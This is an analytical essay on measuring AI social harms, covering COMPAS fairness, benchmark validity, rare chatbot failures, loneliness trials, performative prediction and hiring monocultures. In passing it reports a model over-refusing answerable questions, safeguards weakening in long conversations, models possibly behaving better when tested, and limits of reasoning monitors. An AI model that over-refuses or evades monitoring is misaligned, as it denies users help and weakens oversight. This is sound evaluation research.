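People who agree about the data may still disagree about how to measure fairness. The best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, it had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that the high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups, since about the same share of Black and white defendants with that label went on to reoffend.

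Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found evidence for both claims. She then showed that they are mathematically connected. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk. It depends on three other quantities:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

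Here $p$ is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk. Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.7 in two groups of 1,000 people, but 50% of group A reoffends and 30% of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
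| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone rated high risk, if 70% of them reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 150 | 90 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

A person in group A who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be rated high risk as one in group B, although the tool finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups and a high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both. The developer could equalise the false positive rates by rating more people in group B high risk. If the tool still found 70% of reoffenders, raising group B's false positive rate to 30% would add 120 false positives, and only half of the group's high-risk ratings would then be correct. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the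 tool produces no false positives.

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for both groups, this difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was closer to two because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

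Choosing between the criteria is a value judgement because they protect different interests. A judge who wants "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant has reason to prefer equal PPV, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Both are easy to calculate, but more precise calculations would not show whose interest should come first.

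The harm also depends on how the court uses the score. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the maximum were 24 months and the minimum 12, non-reoffenders in group A would serve about two months longer on average than those in group B. If a high score led to extra support instead of a longer sentence, the same false positives might benefit the people wrongly scored as high-risk.

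The cutoff for "high risk" also involves a trade-off. ProPublica set it at a score of 4, and some critics wanted 7. Chouldechova found large differences in error rates at both. A higher cutoff falsely labels fewer people as high risk but misses more reoffenders. Published estimates of how much worse it is to miss a reoffender than to falsely label someone range from 2.6 times to more than 15 times.

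Jacobs and Wallach argue that presenting this as a mathematical debate hides a choice about values from the people it affects most. That is a fair criticism of how the debate went, but the mathematics was also useful, because without it both sides could have gone on believing that a better tool would satisfy everyone.

The base rates also have a validity problem, because COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and neither fairness criterion would reveal this. An assessor could find that the tool meets either criterion and still be measuring arrests rather than reoffending, much as the health algorithm accurately predicted costs rather than health needs.

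### Harm compared with what?

Even with an agreed definition and threshold, a bad result is a harm from an AI system only if the system made things worse. To establish this, assessors have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the system. They cannot observe both outcomes for the same person, so they have to estimate the second, usually from a similar group of people who were not subject to the system.

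Auditors also have to decide what "without the system" means. If a court stops using a risk score, judges will decide without it, and their decisions may be more or less biased against Black defendants than the score. Where judges are more biased, even a biased score could reduce the court's overall bias, and an audit of the score alone would not detect the improvement.

In the hospital study, the answer depends on the comparison. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that enrolling people at random among those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, so the doctors' judgement changed it little. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%. The study did not estimate whom doctors would have chosen without an algorithm.

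The study establishes that the algorithm gave sicker Black patients lower priority, which is strong evidence of unequal treatment. It did not estimate how many Black patients became sicker because they missed out on the programme, so the size of the resulting harm to health is unknown. Estimating this would require knowing how much the programme would have helped each patient. Health systems avoid this question by assuming that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

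A system can also change the evidence that assessors need. If the programme improved the health of patients with high scores, those scores would look too high afterwards. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind. The problem is harder in court. If a judge detains every defendant with a high score, nobody can find out which of them would have reoffended if released.

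Harms that affect many people slightly are especially hard to detect. If a chatbot raised the share of its users who develop depression in a year from 5.0% to 5.1%, an additional 10,000 people would develop it among 10 million users. A standard randomised trial would need roughly 750,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest medical chatbot trial described above had 13,917 participants in total.

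Companies can study more people by using their own records, but the comparison then becomes less reliable. People may turn to chatbots because they are lonely, so heavy users could have worse mental health even if the chatbot helped them. Many of them will also have lost a job, moved house or spent more time on social media. A doctor treating one of them cannot tell whether that person is among the extra 10,000.

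Randomisation is even less useful when a harm reaches people who do not use the system. An experimenter can withhold a chatbot from half of a group, but cannot keep that half from reading news that other people wrote with one. If AI-generated material lowers trust in newspapers, it may do so in both halves, and comparing them would then show no effect. Researchers could compare whole towns or countries instead, but there are far fewer of these than there are people, and they differ in many other ways.

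### Do technical measures do any better?

Many technical measures have similar definition problems. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a systematic review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which relied on contested definitions or gave none. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which draws on the same review, reports that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

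*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested the validity of 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them and checking whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge generally agreed, but those for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content often agreed only weakly. Correlations between pairs measuring the same concept were frequently close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore make a model look better or worse on "bias" by choosing a different benchmark.

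The capability benchmarks had a separate problem, poor discriminant validity. Rankings from a reasoning test matched those from knowledge tests about as well as those from other reasoning tests, so the two kinds of test may measure much the same thing. Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model, also tended to produce similar rankings, and sharing a format predicted agreement better than testing the same concept did.

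BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, may also measure reasoning ability. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with performance on reasoning benchmarks than with performance on other bias benchmarks. A BBQ score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

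Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from earlier in 2026, show how accuracy on a standard bias test could mislead a reader. Accuracy on the test's answerable questions fell from 88% to 81% and then 72% over recent versions, while the bias scores for Opus 4.8 stayed close to zero. When the model got one of these questions wrong, it almost always replied that the answer could not be determined, even though the text gave it. A reader who treated accuracy as a measure of bias would have concluded that the model was becoming more prejudiced, when it was mainly becoming too cautious.

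A 2026 critique of the Opus 4.8 system card applies the same reasoning to alignment, which is roughly whether a model's aims and conduct are what its developer intends. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low. The critique finds some of the card's conclusions more confident than the methods justify, though it does not claim that the model is unsafe. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's written reasoning, for example, could miss reasoning the model never wrote down, and Anthropic's own white-box work confirmed this limit. This is a weakness in content validity, because the monitor covers only part of what it is supposed to measure.

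The critique also questions the use of closely related models as judges. Opus 4.7 summarised its successor's training transcripts and scored the successor on one of the main evaluations, and a variant of Opus 4.7 helped conduct the automated audit. Anthropic tested for favouritism by checking whether the judge gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's, but two models with similar training could also share blind spots. If they do, their agreement is weak evidence of convergent validity, like agreement between two risk scores that both rely on arrests. Outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs reduce the problem, although Anthropic's related models still did most of the auditing.

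These examples suggest that social and technical measurement differ mainly in degree. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues use one framework to measure a model's capabilities, behaviour and effects on people. They point out that even "mathematical reasoning" means different things to different benchmark designers.

The best argument that measuring social harms differs in kind from measuring technical performance is that it depends on values. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that many of the harms in AI safety debates exist only in relation to competing values and interests. People who define mathematical reasoning differently can still agree that a proof is correct, but a court has no comparable way to check which false positive rate is fair. Causation is another difference, because a benchmark score describes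 only what a model did on a test, while a claim of harm also depends on what would have happened without the model.

But neither difference matches the boundary between technical and socio-technical assessment. Alignment is a property of a model, yet people disagree about its meaning almost as much as they do about fairness. And some social harms are easy to define and trace. Jacobs and Wallach describe how the UK's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The loss is a sum of money with a known cause, and testers could have predicted it by entering the same wages with a different claim date.

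## Why do tests before release miss social harms?

Testers could have found the Universal Credit fault by changing one date. Much more thorough testing would still miss many other social harms, even if everyone agreed on how to define and measure them. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish a system's first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or toxic, from its second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it. Most benchmarks for generative AI examine one reply to one prompt, so they measure only first-order effects. A harm may be too rare to appear in such a test, or it may take weeks to build up. It may also depend on how people react to the system, on many systems acting together, or on a use that nobody expected.

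### Rare failures among millions of users

Suppose a chatbot passes 3,000 safety tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. By the usual 95% standard, a failure rate remains plausible as long as this chance is at least 5%. The highest plausible rate is therefore given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

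If a chatbot passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If people hold 100 million conversations with it every day, it could fail in as many as 100,000 of them. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 100,000. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million clean results.

Even this calculation overstates what a clean result shows, because tests are rarely independent. Testers often write one prompt and then vary its wording. The test set in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for example, has 7,725 prompts, made up of 25 paraphrases each of 309 queries. If a model always treated paraphrases alike, a clean result on all of them would count as only 309 tests, and the limit would be about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 2,600. The rule also assumes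 that the tests resemble real conversations, that graders notice every failure, and that the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These categories overlap. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Raicu in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, so the first two percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week (*ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*).

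These figures show how often a rare kind of failure would have the chance to occur. Some people in any population this large will be in crisis, and their signs of distress do not mean that ChatGPT caused the distress or gave them a bad answer.

A random sample of conversations would barely test for such failures. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages indicate possible psychosis or mania, so 3,000 randomly chosen messages would most likely include none. Testers therefore have to write difficult cases on purpose. In OpenAI's set of more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response 27% of the time, and an updated version did so 92% of the time. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, because the company built the tests around cases its models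 were handling badly. Tests like these can show which model responds better, but not how many people will receive a bad reply.

These conversations are also hard to count after release because they are rare. About 100 in a million messages show signs of psychosis. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of those messages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. Human judgement doesn't fully solve the problem, since the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

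### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Testers can learn more from a small sample by measuring near misses. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that it refuses 199 times out of 200 still has a 0.5% chance of succeeding. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A tester who tries the prompt once will probably record a pass and miss the risk.

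The method estimates this probability for each test prompt and extrapolates from the ten highest. If $Q(n)$ is the highest probability to expect among $n$ prompts, then for large $n$ it approximately follows

$$-\log\bigl(-\log Q(n)\bigr) \approx c + d\,\log n$$

where $c$ and $d$ come from fitting a straight line to the test results. Suppose the most dangerous prompt out of 100 works 0.1% of the time, and the most dangerous out of 1,000 works 1% of the time. Extending the line gives about 5% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

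Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their sample sizes and models, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The remaining forecasts could be very wrong, because the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. A developer could use such a forecast as a warning that more prompts will probably find a failure, but it isn't a precise estimate.

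More testing can therefore help find rare failures, provided someone can specify the failure and recognise it in a single output. Jones and colleagues could check for a particular sentence or a keyword such as "bleach", but no keyword identifies a reply that makes a person dependent on a chatbot. Jones and colleagues also assumed that prompts after release would have the same mix as the test prompts, and did not study what happens when people start using a model differently. Only records of real use can show what the mix is and how it changes.

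### Harm that builds up over time

A model can also become less safe during a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) likewise reports that safety in the first turn does not reliably predict safety later, when a user keeps applying pressure. Existing conversation tests commonly last only three to ten turns.

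A grader who reads replies one at a time could pass every one and still miss a harm that builds up across them. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes how individually harmless responses can accumulate until they reinforce a user's delusional language.

Longer tests can reveal much of this. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes tests in which a later request becomes worrying only in light of earlier messages or an earlier conversation. The company also gave ChatGPT short, temporary notes about previous signs of serious risk. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of potential harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, so readers cannot tell how many responses remained unsafe.

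Simulated conversations are much less useful for studying changes in users. The largest early trial of such changes was a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation.

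People who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier, socialised less with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is a correlation. Participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led some of them to talk more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the two research questions that the team registered in advance, which were about the type of voice and conversation, not the amount of use.

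At the same level of daily use, people assigned either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned text, but these advantages faded among heavier users. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier and less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones. Average loneliness fell a little over the four weeks, but every participant had a chatbot, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of holidays or the season.

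A trial published in November 2026 comes closer to isolating the effect of use itself. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants. The block lasted two weeks for 306 randomly chosen participants and one day for the other 319.

Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to roughly the 46th. The two-week group also met more people in person and did not spend significantly more or less time working. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness remained. But the researchers found no significant effect on participants' emotional state or overall psychological well-being.

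Participants mostly used AI for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some people in the two-week group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. A correct answer to a spreadsheet question would pass a safety test, yet it may replace a short conversation with a colleague. This explanation is tentative because it rests on participants' own accounts and an exploratory analysis. Participants also knew they had given up AI, which might have encouraged them to be more sociable or to report feeling better.

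Other evidence suggests that the effects depend on the product and the person. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, then 439 of them again about a year later. People who remained more involved with the chatbots had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with others. The associations were small, the study was observational, and the 63% who didn't return may differ from those who did. By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day randomised trial with 183 people in which daily chats with an AI companion, compared with playing word games, had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships and were less habit-forming.

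A trial of several weeks with volunteers before a product's release would detect effects that appear quickly but might miss slower ones. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while how much time they normally spent on AI each day made no difference. A new product has no long-standing users to study, so a company can learn about effects that take years only by following people who already use it.

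### Predictions that change what they predict

When people act on a prediction, they can change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a customer more interest because a model predicts that the customer is likely to default. The higher payments then make default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences its own target.

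Suppose 20% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest interest rate. The bank raises its rate in line with predicted risk, and every 10 percentage points of predicted risk add 2 points of real risk. A model trained on old loans, all at the lowest rate, predicts 20%. The bank raises its rate accordingly and 24% default. After retraining on the new data, the model predicts 24%, the bank charges still more, and 24.8% default. If $b$ is the original default rate and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback, repeated retraining leads to a prediction of

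$$p^{*} = \frac{b}{1-\varepsilon} = \frac{0.20}{1-0.2} = 0.25$$

At this point, the model predicts that 25% of borrowers will default, and 25% do. Further retraining changes nothing, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find no error, even though five of every 100 borrowers default only because the bank acted on the prediction.

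In general, a model's error after release is its performative risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\;\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's settings, $\ell$ is its error on one case $Z$, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases that results once people act on the model. A standard test uses cases from before release, and testers generally don't know how the distribution will change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers predictions that come true because people act on them and predictions that turn out false for the same reason. A forecast of light traffic on one road, for instance, may attract enough drivers to cause a jam.

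Feedback can even make a harmful model appear to improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer cancer patients radiotherapy at the end of life because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients predicted to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

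The table uses invented numbers for 100 patients in each group. The last column gives the AUC, a common measure of accuracy. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen survivor higher than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.50.

| Hospital's policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
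|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model's accuracy rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. When treatment succeeds, the predicted risks look too high afterwards, so a hospital that monitors only accuracy might abandon a tool that saves lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved these results for a simple setting, with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or nobody. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the example shows that accuracy before or after release does not establish that a model benefits patients.

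More tests on historical records would not have exposed this mistake. A clinician who knew how each kind of tumour responds to treatment could have predicted it without any test, so reasoning about causes can help before release. When nobody knows how people will respond, evaluators have to introduce the system in some places but not others and compare what happens to the people in each, rather than how accurate the predictions are.

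### Effects of many decisions together

Some harms don't show up in any one organisation's records because they depend on what other organisations do. For example, someone rejected by one employer can apply to another, but if both employers use the same screening software, the second may reject them for the same reason.

An algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed that if decision-makers shared components, such as training data or an underlying model, the same individuals and groups would receive bad outcomes from all of them. Experiments on fairness benchmarks supported this for shared training data. The concern matters in practice because a few companies supply much of the market. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the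 largest US companies, used algorithms from one supplier, HireVue.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on real applicants from another supplier, pymetrics. Between 2018 and 2022, about 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications to 156 employers through its platform. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model then recommended some applicants, and employers typically rejected the rest without a person reviewing their applications.

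Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. As in Barcelona, the disparity was larger for some individual positions. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.80 and a statistically significant gap between Black and white applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Most applicants did not report their race, so the study may have missed other cases.

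Rejections also clustered on the same individuals. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if each decision were independent, the figure would be around 3%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, also more than chance would explain. This is partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application in that period.

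For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US employers. The share of applicants whom every employer rejected matched the share that independent decisions would produce. This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers had designed the applications to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ much more, so several employers might independently reject the same weak candidate. The pymetrics study also did not test whether the games predict performance at work, so it cannot show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

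Using different suppliers may not solve the problem. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had language models from ten companies choose between pairs of invented job candidates in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that makes a model follow instructions and behave as its developer wants.

Post-training made the ten models better at choosing candidates whose skills and experience matched the job. It also made their decisions more alike, and the share of candidates rejected by all ten rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely to choose older candidates. This shift appeared in eight of the ten models, though it might look minor in an audit of only one. Across combinations of race, gender and age, the share of candidates rejected by every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, with age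 explaining most of the difference. The models were all fairly small and the candidates were fictional, so the percentages may not apply to the products employers use.

Making each model more accurate may not reduce the failures that models share. In one comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that improving individual models left the pattern of shared failures mostly unchanged.

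Researchers disagree about how much harm results when employers share an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that sharing an algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If three people apply for two jobs, one will be left without a job whether the employers rank them identically or differently. If the rankings are identical, the candidate ranked second gets the second job. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

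This is a good answer to the claim that shared screening raises unemployment, but it doesn't settle who goes without work or for how long. When employers use different selection methods, someone who loses out this year may do better next year, whereas a shared method could exclude the same people repeatedly. No study here has followed applicants long enough to find out whether this happens.

More testing can help with this kind of harm if testers examine several models together. Bone and colleagues found the overlap between ten models without involving any real applicants. A developer testing only its own product could not have found it. No laboratory test can establish which employers use which model or where people apply, and the researchers who studied pymetrics needed the supplier's records to learn this.

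### Uses the developer did not plan for

Testers also have to guess what people will use a system for, which is especially hard with general-purpose chatbots because users can ask for almost anything. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that people had turned to ChatGPT for deeply personal decisions as well as for search, coding and writing. Such personal uses may be a small share of the total. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. A test set that matched this mix would contain 19 such messages in every thousand, too few for testers to learn much about how the model handles them.

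People also change how they use chatbots over time. Among the 331 people in Zhang and colleagues' survey who were still using chatbots a year later, the number who described their use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start also tended to use them more for companionship later. This pattern shows why a developer cannot rely on what people say they want when they sign up, although companionship was an expected use on Character.AI.

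Even a well-known risk can take a form that existing tests do not cover. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm. But it acknowledged that ChatGPT might miss the danger when a user who has not slept for two nights feels invincible and enthusiastically announces that they can drive around the clock. This user does not mention self-harm or ask for anything prohibited. OpenAI said that ChatGPT might subtly reinforce the belief by responding with curiosity.

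Routine tests can come late even when a developer has already recognised a possible harm. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests in October 2025. Its researchers had been studying emotional reliance at least seven months earlier, because they helped run the trial on loneliness and dependence published that March.

More testing can help a great deal once a use is known, as OpenAI's improvement on mental health conversations suggests. Developers can discover some unexpected uses before release by consulting likely users, and more by running trials in which people choose their own tasks. But a short trial can miss uses that take months to develop, as when a student who started with homework help may begin confiding in the system. Finding those uses requires observing what people do with the released product.

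## Who looks for social harms, and what do they leave out?

Developers, their customers, regulators, academics and journalists can all watch how people use a released product. What they find depends on the measures they have, the records they can get and what they stand to lose by looking.

### Measures and audits in academic research

The review by Rismani and colleagues gives the broadest picture of what computer scientists have learned to measure. In 257 peer-reviewed papers, they found 791 measures for checking an AI system against any of eleven ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy and dignity. Of these measures, 57.3% examine the model, 42.6% examine its output, and 25.4% examine how users interact with the output. The shares overlap because one measure can cover several parts of a system. Very few measures cover a whole system, and most of those estimate its energy use or emissions.

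Fairness, transparency, privacy and trust account for about 90% of the measures. The other seven principles share only 79. Every measure of dignity, solidarity or autonomy involves people using the system, so it takes more work to apply than a formula for comparing error rates. But trust has 84 measures, and nearly all of them also involve users, so the extra work alone doesn't explain why the other principles have so few.

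About a quarter of the measures (205) relate to what the review calls social system harms, meaning large-scale effects on society. Most of these (139) concern transparency, such as whether users understand why a model made a prediction, and none concerns cultural, economic or political harm.

Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. For example, the HONEST score is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It measures a hazard, but not who reads the sentences or how they are affected. Only 26.9% of the measures they examined came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result.

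The database search covered papers from January 2017 to August 2023, so it largely predates research on how chatbots affect their users, including the trials on loneliness described above. It also targeted measures in computing research, so it would have missed much work in medicine and the social sciences. The review is good evidence of the tools computer scientists had built by 2023, but weaker evidence of what anyone knows today.

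Audits of particular systems have a similar focus. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) collected 341 academic studies published between 2018 and 2022. Most examined a product, model or algorithm. Only about 15 were "ecosystem audits", which study the communities and institutions around a system. In one, researchers held workshops with families and frontline workers affected by child welfare algorithms. The true number of such studies must be higher, because the collection leaves out economics, sociology and general journals such as *Science*, which published the study of the hospital algorithm.

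### What developers publish and what outsiders add

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared how developers and outside evaluators assess foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They scored 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

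A report scored 0 on a topic if it mentioned no evaluation, 1 if it only alluded to one, 2 if it gave a concrete result but little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to interpret the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluators' reports averaged 2.64.

The way the researchers found their sources probably exaggerates this gap. They found outside evaluations mainly by searching for each topic, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it had evaluated bias. They included developers' release reports regardless of content, and scored them 0 for every topic they omitted. On the other hand, 0.77 may be too high for developers. The paper's quarterly figures for the 186 release reports average about 0.56, and the paper also gives 0.77 as the figure for academic developers alone, the best-scoring group.

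Scores varied widely between companies and topics:

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Data and moderation labour | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

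Reporting changed over the period these averages cover. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for its models up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for the latest model in the study. Across all developers, the average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The average score for bias also declined, though less steadily, and recovered to 1.09 in the last quarter studied.

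Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail a source gave about an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was sound, so a full account of a poor benchmark could earn a 3. They also excluded effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality or employment, because these depend on how someone deploys the model. The high score for outsiders therefore mostly reflects thorough testing of models and is not evidence that anyone was measuring social harms.

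In 2023, leading developers promised the US government that they would check their models before release. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviews ten of the resulting self-audits and finds hardly any realistic uses in education, creative work or public policy. The companies concentrated on stopping hostile users in hypothetical scenarios, and used generative models to estimate effects on people.

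Companies have since changed some of their practices. OpenAI, for example, has estimated distress among its actual users. But Anthropic used a simulated user to test for emotional dependence, so the last of these criticisms still applies.

### Developers' reasons for reporting narrowly

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers about their reasons. Some of the reasons were technical. One interviewee said that bias depends heavily on context and that no evaluations existed for it. This is reasonable, because the developer of a general-purpose model may not know whether a customer will use it to screen tenants or to write birthday cards. A single bias score could also mislead readers, because different bias benchmarks agree poorly with each other. Other interviewees said that new methods take time to design and that there were too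 few staff to run them, especially at non-profits.

A lack of methods cannot explain the decline in environmental reporting after 2022, because developers already knew how to describe their hardware and estimate its emissions. One interviewee said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said that their company considered bias "to a reasonable extent" but played it down because of the political climate.

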